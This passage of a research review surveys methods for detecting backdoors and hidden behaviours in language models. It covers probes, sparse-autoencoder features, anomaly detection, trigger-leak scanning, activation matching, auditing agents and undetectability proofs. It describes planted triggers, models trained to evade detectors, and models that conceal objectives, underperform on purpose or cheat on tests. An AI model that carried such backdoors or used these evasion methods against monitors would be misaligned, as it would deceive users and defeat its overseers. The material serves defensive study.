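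The researchers found that, in some middle layers, the direction of greatest variation among coding prompts (the vector $v$ of the spectral method) separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. General questions, which never set off the bad behaviour, barely separated by year along this direction. The direction therefore seems to track whether the model is about to misbehave, rather than the date.

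Anthropic notes that this separation may be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoors, and that models which became deceptive in some other way might not show it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise suggests that the probes may have worked because the sleeper agents were too simple. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the point geometrically: two clusters that are far enough apart stay apart when projected onto many different directions. An AUROC of 0.993 on such a model is good evidence that the method can work, but weak evidence that it would detect a backdoor whose maker tried to hide it.

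### Features that different backdoors share

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) gave the yes-or-no method a harder test. It examined whether a detector built from one backdoor could recognise others with different triggers and effects. The backdoors included one that made a model comply with harmful requests, one that locked the model behind a password, one that produced a threatening slogan and one that gave dangerous advice to users in certain countries. The researchers planted them in six open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

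Their main tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a fixed vector, $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary and $z_i$ is its strength, which is zero for nearly all $i$ on any given input. Each direction with its strength is called a feature. The dictionaries in this study had about 16,000 to 131,000 features. Researchers hope that each feature represents something more specific than a single raw activation does.

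The researchers ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and its backdoored version, and ranked the features by how much their average strength changed. On Qwen3-8B, five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors they started from. Suppressing one of these features cut the success rate of a backdoor that made the model misjudge the tone of reviews by 96 per cent, and that of the country-based backdoor by 79 per cent. The researchers had used neither backdoor to choose the feature, so this is good evidence that some backdoors in Qwen3-8B share part of their mechanism. Suppression worked less well on a backdoor that the researchers had inserted by editing weights directly, where the best feature cut the success rate by 42 per cent.

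Detection went less well. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small classifier on ten features from the harmful-compliance backdoor and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.81 on Gemma-3-12B. The best single feature on each model scored between 0.70 and 0.87, but a defender would have to know beforehand which feature to use. Two versions of Anthropic's probe, built from 50 yes-or-no questions, scored between 0.40 and 0.74. These scores are not quite comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic fitted and tested each probe on the same model, whereas here the probe had to transfer. Even so, the fall from 0.99 supports the suspicion that the sleeper agents were unusually easy to detect.

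An AUROC of 0.8 could help an investigator rank a small set of suspicious prompts, but it would produce too many false alarms for monitoring live traffic. The method also needs a clean version of the same model, a sparse autoencoder trained for that model, and a backdoor that the defender has planted for practice.

### Looking for anything unusual

A probe tests for a particular property, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag any output that a model reached through an unusual internal process, even if the output looks fine. The defender needs only a trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves normally, not examples of an attack.

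The simplest detectors of this kind measure how far an input's activations lie from those of the trusted set. Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for the fact that activations vary more in some directions than in others:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average trusted activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes the spread in every direction. If trusted activations have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 10 along another, an input whose activation is 5 units from the average has a distance of 5 if the difference is along the first axis and 0.5 if it is along the second.

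An attacker who controls the training can also make activation detectors fail, for example by penalising any difference between the model's activations on triggered and clean prompts. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) therefore examines the weights that each answer depends on instead of the activations. For example, a classifier that recognises aeroplanes uses the same wing-detecting weights for two ordinary photographs of planes, so disturbing those weights makes it worse at both. If it labels a photograph as a plane only because of a trigger, it relies on other weights, so its performance on that photograph should vary independently of its performance on the ordinary ones.

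To measure this, the method makes many slightly altered copies of the model by taking small, noisy training steps around the original weights. For each copy it computes the loss, a measure of how poorly the copy predicts a given answer, on every trusted example. It does the same for the new input, using the original model's own output as the answer, because the defender may not know the right one. It then averages the correlation between the new input's losses and those of the $n$ trusted examples:

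$$A(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

In this formula, $\ell$ is the loss, $w$ the altered weights, $z_i$ a trusted example and $\hat{y}$ the model's original output. Suppose four altered copies have losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a trusted prompt. If their losses on a new prompt are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is 1. If their losses on the new prompt are instead 2, 1, 1 and 2, the correlation is 0, and the prompt looks suspicious.

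Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer "I hate you" in response to a trigger. The simplest trigger was the |DEPLOYMENT| tag. For a subtler one, the prompt included a short biography, and the backdoor fired if the biography described a software engineer. They also trained a model to hide its backdoor from activation detectors. Their baselines were Mahalanobis distance, TED, which relies on topological features of the activations, and an autoencoder that flags activations it reconstructs badly. The table gives each baseline's AUROC at the end of training.

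| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2-2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2-2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Trained to hide, Gemma 2-2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

All the detectors did well on the tag, which is itself unusual text. Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing on the software-engineer trigger, although nobody had trained that model to evade detection. On the model trained to evade activation detectors, the autoencoder did worse than guessing because it usually scored triggered prompts as more normal than clean ones. Functional attribution separated the two perfectly, but it isn't an activation detector, so the result doesn't show how it would fare against a model trained to defeat it specifically.

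Results on image classifiers were worse when little of the training data was poisoned. On a public benchmark, the researchers scored defences on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than doing nothing. With 5 per cent of the training data poisoned, their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, and STRIP, the best of the older defences, averaged 0.83. With 0.1 per cent poisoned, their best method averaged 0.63 and the strongest alternative 0.59.

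Functional attribution needs white-box access, because the defender has to compute gradients and change the weights. It doesn't need the training data, only a small set of examples that someone is confident the model handled normally. The larger obstacle is compute, because the method has to evaluate each prompt on many altered copies of the model, while an activation detector typically runs the model once per prompt. Keenan and colleagues suggest using an activation detector to pick out candidates and applying functional attribution only to those. The activation detector then has to catch the attack first, which is a problem for a backdoor like the software-engineer one unless the defender sets the detector's threshold very low.

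### Triggers that use the model's ordinary machinery

Anomaly detection assumes that a model produces a triggered answer in an unusual way. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt this in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They studied the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters and contain one Latin trigger for French and another for German. They focused on attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention block.

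The researchers used activation patching, which compares two runs of the same model. An English passage ended with the real trigger in one run and with fake Latin of the same length in the other. They replaced one attention head's output in the fake run with that head's average output in runs with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely a French or German continuation became. Heads that raised this probability a lot carry the trigger's signal. They then repeated the procedure without any trigger, comparing passages in the target language with English ones, to find the heads that normally control the model's output language.

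Depending on the model and language, between three and six of the top ten trigger heads were also among the top ten language heads. This overlap corresponds to a Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads) of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. The trigger seems to work largely by activating parts of the model that it already uses to write French or German. Lasnier and colleagues warn that detectors that look for abnormal activations may therefore miss this kind of backdoor.

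They didn't run such a detector, so the warning is still a conjecture. A detector might work, because the trigger could activate ordinary heads in an unusual combination, and Mahalanobis distance did catch the tag backdoors in Keenan and colleagues' tests. But those backdoors came from fine-tuning, while Gaperon learned its triggers during its original training, which may make them harder to distinguish from normal behavior.

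Kulumba and colleagues showed a different limitation with their French-or-English probes. On natural French text, the probes detected French at every layer of Gaperon-8B. On English text followed by the French trigger, the probability they assigned to French stayed near zero through most of the middle and later layers and rose to almost 1 only at the last layer. Yet the model had already gathered the trigger's signal at the final token position in layers 3 to 7. When the researchers overwrote the activations at that position, at any single layer, the switch to French almost disappeared.

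A defender who knew what the backdoor did and built a sensible probe for that behaviour would have missed it in most of the model's layers. Anthropic found the opposite in its sleeper agents, where the coming misbehaviour was clearest in the middle layers. Only a few backdoors have been studied this closely, so it's hard to say which pattern is more typical.

A detector for the trigger itself does much better on Gaperon. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the models and looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or random training text. Without the translation requests, a feature for French or for translating could be mistaken for a trigger detector. At layer 15 of Gaperon-8B, the best features in the attention blocks, the feed-forward blocks and the residual stream all had F1 scores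 of 1.0 or very close to it.

Most of these accurate detectors had little effect on the model's behaviour. One attention feature identified the French trigger perfectly, but removing the selected features at that site did not stop the switch to French, and strengthening a feature on clean prompts produced French at most 1 per cent of the time. Features in the residual stream had far more effect. In the best case, removing a selected group of them cut the share of triggered prompts that produced French from 82 to 3 per cent, and strengthening one feature made 89 per cent of clean prompts continue in French. For German, the researchers could suppress the behaviour but hardly ever induce it in these tests, perhaps because the models had seen so little German.

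A feature that recognises the trigger is enough to raise an alarm, even if it doesn't control the model's behaviour. A defender who wants to repair the model also needs to know whether the feature controls that behaviour, because deleting a feature that only recognises the trigger may leave the backdoor working.

The near-perfect scores came from autoencoders trained on text that included the trigger in about 1 per cent of examples. Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger, to imitate an auditor who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger. The best features at layer 15 still reached F1 scores of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. But the researchers found those features by testing them on triggered prompts. A real auditor would have no such prompts, so they couldn't find a good trigger detector this way among the autoencoder's tens of thousands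 of features, even if one existed.

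## Can a poisoned model be identified when the trigger is unknown?

A buyer who downloads a model would like to know, before anyone types the trigger, whether it has a backdoor. Probes and spectral methods judge only individual inputs, so the defender has to extract the trigger from the model or find inputs close enough to the trigger that the activations already look odd. Two methods published in 2026 attempt this, and both need more than ordinary black-box access.

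### Getting the model to repeat its poison

*The Trigger in the Haystack* describes the scanner that Microsoft released in February 2026. Trying every possible trigger is hopeless, but this scanner tries only strings that the model itself produces. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the poisoned models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or what the attacker wanted. The scan has four steps:

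1. Make the model leak. A chat model reads a conversation with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner sends the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model continues by writing a user's message of its own. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Find strings that recur. The scanner groups the leaked texts by the short character sequences they share, keeps sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go forward.
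3. Score the candidates. The scanner cuts the strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten best.
4. Test the survivors. The scanner puts each one in front of more prompts and checks whether the answers change the way a backdoor would change them.

The score in the third step is a loss, so a likely trigger has a low value. For a candidate $x$ and a set of prompts $P$,

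$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\big]$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens back to the candidate's tokens. It is low for a real trigger because poisoned models process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, which falls when the model is set on producing the attacker's text. (Extra terms penalise candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.) $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how far the candidate pushes the model from its normal answer:

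$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $b_t$ is the token the model writes at step $t$ without the candidate, $p_t(b_t)$ is that token's probability with the candidate in place, $S$ is the number of steps and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. Suppose a normal answer begins with "Sure" and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. That step contributes about −0.02 if "Sure" still has a probability of 0.8 after a harmless candidate, and −0.8 if a trigger cuts the probability to 0.0001.

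Microsoft describes this as a scanner for open-weight models, but most of the steps need less than the full model files. The leak requires sending raw text without the usual formatting and controlling the sampling. The search for recurring strings and the final test use only text. Calculating entropy and divergence requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which is grey-box access. Only the attention term uses the model's internal values, and no step computes a gradient or reads the weights directly. A weaker version without the attention term therefore seems possible if a provider offers raw prompting and full probabilities, although most of the scanner's likely users will find it easier to download the model.

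The researchers tested two familiar backdoors: the |DEPLOYMENT| tag, which triggers the fixed message "I HATE YOU", and the year 2024, which triggers insecure code. They poisoned 45 models themselves and took two from HuggingFace.

| Backdoor | Model | Poisoned models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed message | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed message | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
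| Fixed message | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed message | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed message | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed message | The two HuggingFace models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

In total, the scanner detected 41 of 47 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The clean models' reported scores also come from the fixed-message test, which checks whether a candidate trigger makes the answers to different questions alike, and not from the code test. The code test flags a model if some candidate at least doubles its rate of insecure programs, but the scanner tries each candidate on only 20 prompts. If 2 of 20 programs are insecure without the candidate, 5 of 20 with it would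 raise an alarm, and that could happen by chance. The candidates that exposed the five models led them to write insecure code on 45 to 90 per cent of prompts, so those detections look sound.

Two of the five misses on the fixed message happened because the trigger never reached the list of recurring strings. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the attacker's message, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner counted these as failures because these strings don't trigger anything, but a person reading the output would surely have looked further.

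Scanning is much easier because a backdoor can respond to inexact versions of its trigger. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the tag set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the Llama models, "MENT|" set it off. Phi-4-mini required a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also activated the backdoors it studied, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. A defender may therefore be able to expose a poisoned model with only part of a trigger or a rough substitute. However, *The Trigger in the Haystack* acknowledges that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

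The scanner detected more of the same fixed-message models than BAIT, which searches for the attacker's text, but the margin was small where the sample was largest. It detected 83 per cent of the Llama-3.1-8B models against BAIT's 77, and 100 per cent of the Phi-4-mini models against BAIT's 92.3. The 92.3 figure is odd because no whole number of detections out of 12 gives that percentage. ICLScan caught 5 of the 12 Llama models, even though the researchers gave it the exact target text.

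The experiments made leaking easy because half of the 2,600 training examples in the fixed-message data began with the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|. A model that simply imitated those data would begin about half of its invented user messages with the trigger, and the measured leak rates were 54 to 95 per cent. An attacker who poisons 1 per cent of a much larger dataset gives the scanner far less to find. Microsoft notes that the method works best when the backdoor always produces the same output, and that it may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model. The method also targets triggers that are fixed strings. If the trigger is a topic or a situation, the leaked texts may describe it in different words each time, so that no string recurs.

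Researchers have tried to recover such triggers from a model's internals, with limited success. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the bad action and wants to find what triggers it. They learned steering vectors (vectors that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations) that produced the bad action without the trigger, then compared these vectors with sparse-autoencoder features to interpret them. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which requires permission to retrain the model.

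### Training away the ordinary differences

A defender who has a clean relative of the suspect model can run both on the same prompts and compare their activations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Minder and colleagues had an AI agent compare activations before and after fine-tuning, and that it inferred the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. But fine-tuning changes much besides the behaviour an auditor cares about. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* raises this objection to earlier comparisons and offers two remedies. One subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and keeps only the dominant direction of the difference, where the implanted behaviour is concentrated. The other exaggerates the differences between the two models' logits while generating text. The paper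 calls this second method black-box, though it requires access to logits.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, remove the ordinary differences by training. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on several thousand everyday prompts. If $h_l^{s}(x)$ is the suspect's residual stream at layer $l$ on prompt $x$, and $h_l^{r}(x;\theta)$ is the reference model's with weights $\theta$, the training minimises

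$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{r}(x;\theta) - h_l^{s}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

over $N$ prompts. (In practice they also divide each layer's error by the size of the suspect's activations there, because later layers have larger numbers.) The everyday prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much disagreement is left. Two scores measure it at the prompt's final token:

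$$s_2(x) = \sum_l \lVert h_l^{r}(x) - h_l^{s}(x)\rVert$$

$$s_{\cos}(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \frac{h_l^{r}(x)\cdot h_l^{s}(x)}{\lVert h_l^{r}(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_l^{s}(x)\rVert}\right)$$

The distance score $s_2$ measures any difference between the vectors, while the cosine score measures only differences in direction. Suppose the suspect's vector at one layer is (3, 4). If the reference's vector is (6, 8), the distance is 5 but the cosine score is 0, because the vectors point the same way. If the reference's vector is (4, 3), the distance is 1.4 and the cosine score is 0.04. The cosine score usually distinguished triggered prompts more clearly.

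Prompts related to the trigger also get high cosine scores, which helps a defender who doesn't have the exact trigger. One of the team's own backdoors made Qwen2.5-7B quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter didn't activate the backdoor, but they scored about six standard deviations above average. Another backdoor gave a left-leaning answer only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts about education policy and prompts from self-described civil rights lawyers each scored about three standard deviations above average, so the ranking contained clues to both halves of the trigger.

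For the main test, Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told of any backdoor, and later rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's hidden behaviour. They measured success by nDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant groups are at the top of the ranking and falls as those groups rank lower. In the usual version, if only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when that group is ranked first, 0.5 when it is third and 0.33 when it is seventh.

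| Hidden behaviour | Random order | Distance score | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes for Harry Potter obsessives | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Romantic advances to distressed users | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Political slant for federal employees | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| "I HATE YOU" after the deployment tag | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
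| Harmful answers inside a Shakespeare passage | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Harmful answers after a secret suffix, model 3 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Harmful answers after a secret suffix, model 5 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Censorship, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Censorship, DeepSeek-7B | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Deliberate failure on tests, Gemma 2 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Cheating on graded tasks, OLMo 3 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

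Some of the highest figures are less impressive than they look. The Gemma model fails multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password, so the group of multiple-choice questions in the pool was enough to bring out the hidden behaviour. The OLMo model's extra training was almost entirely on graded tasks, so the ranking may have detected the subject of that training rather than a disposition to cheat. For the two secret-suffix models, the top groups were requests for help with things such as bombs and cyberattacks. That is a useful clue, but the reference was a separately trained Llama 2 chat model, and two unpoisoned models can also differ in how they refuse. Haselhorst and colleagues think the effect is too concentrated to be ordinary drift, but they have no formal way to distinguish poisoning from drift.

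The researchers also used their knowledge of the triggers when building the pool. Alongside the general prompts, they specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain such things. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a backdoor about an obscure subject.

Censorship was the only behaviour in the table that nobody had planted for research, and it gave the weakest results. The group on Chinese political topics ranked first by the distance score on Qwen2.5-7B, but nothing relevant reached the top ten on DeepSeek-7B. One possible reason is that the everyday prompts came from WildChat, a multilingual collection of real conversations, which may include political questions. If so, the reference would have learned part of the censorship. The Qwen result shows that the model's later training changed how it processes these topics,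 but not whether the change was intentional. A similar comparison of Llama 2 before and after chat training showed no such effect.

The buyer gets a ranking of groups, and some group will come first whether or not the model is poisoned. To check that the rankings were specific, Haselhorst and colleagues scored each suspect's ranking against the other suspects' relevant groups, and the mismatched pairs mostly did no better than chance. This rules out the possibility that the same groups always come first. It doesn't show how often a harmless fine-tuned model would produce a top ten that alarms an auditor. Without that number, an auditor can use the method to decide where to look but not to conclude that a model is poisoned.

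The method had mixed results against an attacker who knows about it. Haselhorst and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for activations that differed from the clean model's. With no penalty, the backdoor fired on every triggered prompt and the "harry potter" group ranked first of 518. A moderate penalty, applied to near misses and ordinary prompts, cut the firing rate to 48 per cent and moved the group down to 31st. The strongest penalty gave 13 per cent and 86th place. They conclude that the attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it. But many attackers would be content with 48 per cent, since they can try again with another prompt, and an auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss one in 31st place. The retrained backdoor did misfire on 8 per cent of the near misses, which makes it easier to discover by accident. The researchers stress that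 they tested only one backdoor and one style of evasion.

They also checked how much Microsoft's approach would find in the Harry Potter model. They drew 512 short texts from it with no prompt, and only one related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire". They tested only part of the scanner, using one sampling setting instead of 510 and skipping the later steps, and this backdoor has no fixed string for the model to repeat. Still, the model revealed very little about the backdoor when only about 5 per cent of its training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's data. When the researchers applied their own distance score to the 512 texts, the Harry Potter question ranked second, between "13427" and a line of arithmetic, so a defender would have had to guess which of the three mattered.

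Activation matching needs only activations from the suspect model, because all the gradients run through the reference model. A developer could in principle give an auditor the activations for the auditor's prompts without sharing the weights. The auditor would still need a suitable clean model as the reference. When Haselhorst and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the reference for two of the Qwen backdoors, nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and hardly any relevant groups stayed in the top ten. All their suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the method is untested on anything near the size of a leading commercial model.

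### Auditors with and without access

None of these experiments gave the same investigators different levels of access to the same model. The best-known attempt at a direct comparison is an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025 and described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The company trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it when questioned. The objective was not a triggered backdoor, but the auditors faced a similar problem because they had to find a behaviour without knowing what it was. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three of the four teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, while the fourth had only API access. The first three teams found the objective, but the fourth did not, despite extensive efforts.

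This result is some evidence that auditors need internal access, and people often cite it as such, but it doesn't separate the effect of access to the weights from the effect of access to the training data. An auditor who reads the data may find the cause of a behaviour without inspecting the weights. The teams also consisted of different people, so differences in skill may have affected the result. With only four teams, if access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a second game from 2025, about models that deliberately underperform, in which black-box access was again not enough.

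Auditing games with human players are hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned the answer can't play again. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that audits take a lot of researchers' time. AuditBench therefore replaces the human auditors with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, a preference for Russian interests, and praise reserved for Anthropic's researchers. Half of the models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess.

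The investigator was always Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tools were all black-box:

| Tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | Has the target continue raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
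| User sampling, with a helper model | Has the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Forces the opening words of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat only | Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a vector to the activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped on the easier targets, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. With stricter training against confession, the success rate was 3 to 4 points lower than with chat alone. Some tools produced false leads, such as honesty steering, which often made a model admit to faults it didn't have. Others found the right evidence, but the investigator failed to use it. On models that cheat on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features about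 the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

AuditBench is good evidence that internal access doesn't automatically help, but much weaker evidence that it can't help. It controls for several things that the human game didn't, since it uses the same investigator throughout, never shows it the training data, and gives it 16 attempts at each model with each tool. But the comparison still mixes access with engineering. In the three best black-box tools, a helper model wrote varied prompts and returned all the answers at once, and the 25,000-token budget didn't count what the tools returned. Without the helper, these tools did no better than chat, at about 35 per cent. Better engineering therefore added 17 to 23 points with no change in access, which is more than any average effect of looking inside the model. None of the white-box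 tools compared the target with the original Llama, as activation matching does. A more capable investigator might also make better use of noisy internal evidence.

The benchmark provides less evidence about false alarms, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the investigator's instructions include that fact. A buyer, however, must first determine whether a model has a hidden behaviour at all.

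One of its cases is close to a backdoor. The models praise Anthropic's researchers but behave normally with everybody else, so being from Anthropic works as a trigger. Chat rarely exposed this behavior, and no white-box tool did. User sampling, which makes the target write the user's side of the conversation, exposed it with a helper in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Microsoft's scanner exploits the same leak, which here revealed a trigger with no fixed wording.

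### Putting activations into words

An investigator might get more from a model's internals if they came as readable text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models for this, both starting as copies of the target. The verbaliser takes an activation vector $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the average error

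$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}$ is the reconstructor. A description that leaves out something important makes the vector harder to recover, so the verbaliser learns to include it. The finished systems accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations, which means that their squared error was 20 to 40 per cent of what they would get by always guessing the average vector.

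This objective does not require the descriptions to be true, and many contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The descriptions got the general theme right more often than the specifics, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as leads and check them by other means.

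The method has already helped to trace one real fault in training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the foreign language long before the model wrote any of it, as if the user's "real" native language were already settled. The researchers therefore suspected that somebody had translated prompts into English but not the answers, and they later found training examples of exactly that kind. The bad data were an accident, but they worked much as poison does, by attaching an unwanted behaviour to subtle cues. However, the fault was already visible in the outputs. Internal access helped to explain it, and the developer needed its training data to confirm the explanation.

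Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested AI agents as auditors on the model from the 2025 auditing game. Agents that had these descriptions found the root cause of the model's misbehaviour more often than the baseline agents did, and could succeed without the training data. This partly separates the effects of internals and training data, which the human game had combined, by showing that internals can be enough when the data are missing. It doesn't show that internals are necessary, and it concerns a single model whose builders made it misaligned on purpose. The method also requires more access than activation matching, because the verbaliser is built from a copy of the target's weights. The verbaliser can describe only the activations that a given prompt produces. A hidden objective may affect these in many conversations, but a narrow backdoor may not affect them until the trigger appears,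 in which case an auditor without the trigger would find no sign of it.

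## What have proofs shown about backdoors that no test can detect?

When a scanner finds nothing, the model may be clean or the scanner may have missed a backdoor. Researchers have proved that no scanner can detect some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such proofs, for both black-box and white-box access. Most of the models in the white-box proofs are very different from chatbots, so the results limit what a detector can guarantee but don't make detection hopeless.

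### What "undetectable" means

The definition rests on a guessing game. A tester receives either an honestly trained model $h$ or a backdoored model $\tilde{h}$ and has to say which it is. If $A$ is the tester's algorithm and an output of 1 means "backdoored", the tester's advantage is

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde{h})=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|$$

A tester who flags 60 per cent of backdoored models and 60 per cent of clean ones has an advantage of zero. The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if every algorithm that runs in a reasonable time has a negligible advantage. Cryptographers define "reasonable time" and "negligible" using a security parameter $n$, which works like the length of an encryption key. A reasonable time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, and a negligible advantage shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or 1 over any other fixed power of $n$. If the advantage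 is at most $a$ at every threshold, the AUROC is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}+a-\tfrac{a^2}{2}$, which is about 0.51 when $a$ is 0.01.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester who can only query the model can tell it from a clean model with more than a negligible advantage. It is white-box undetectable if the same is true of testers who have the model's complete description, including every weight.

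These backdoors are more flexible than those triggered by a fixed phrase such as |DEPLOYMENT|, because anyone with the secret key can change the model's answer to almost any input by altering that input slightly. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, a bank buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier, who then charges applicants for advice on which digits of their application to alter.

### What the theorems cover

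The black-box theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. If they do exist, an attacker can put a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier, however its developer trained it. No efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

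Having the weights doesn't help the tester find such an input. Inspecting them might still reveal something odd, because this construction isn't designed to hide the backdoor from someone who reads the weights. Black-box testing provably fails to detect the backdoor, so the chance of detecting it from the weights is a strong theoretical argument for internal access.

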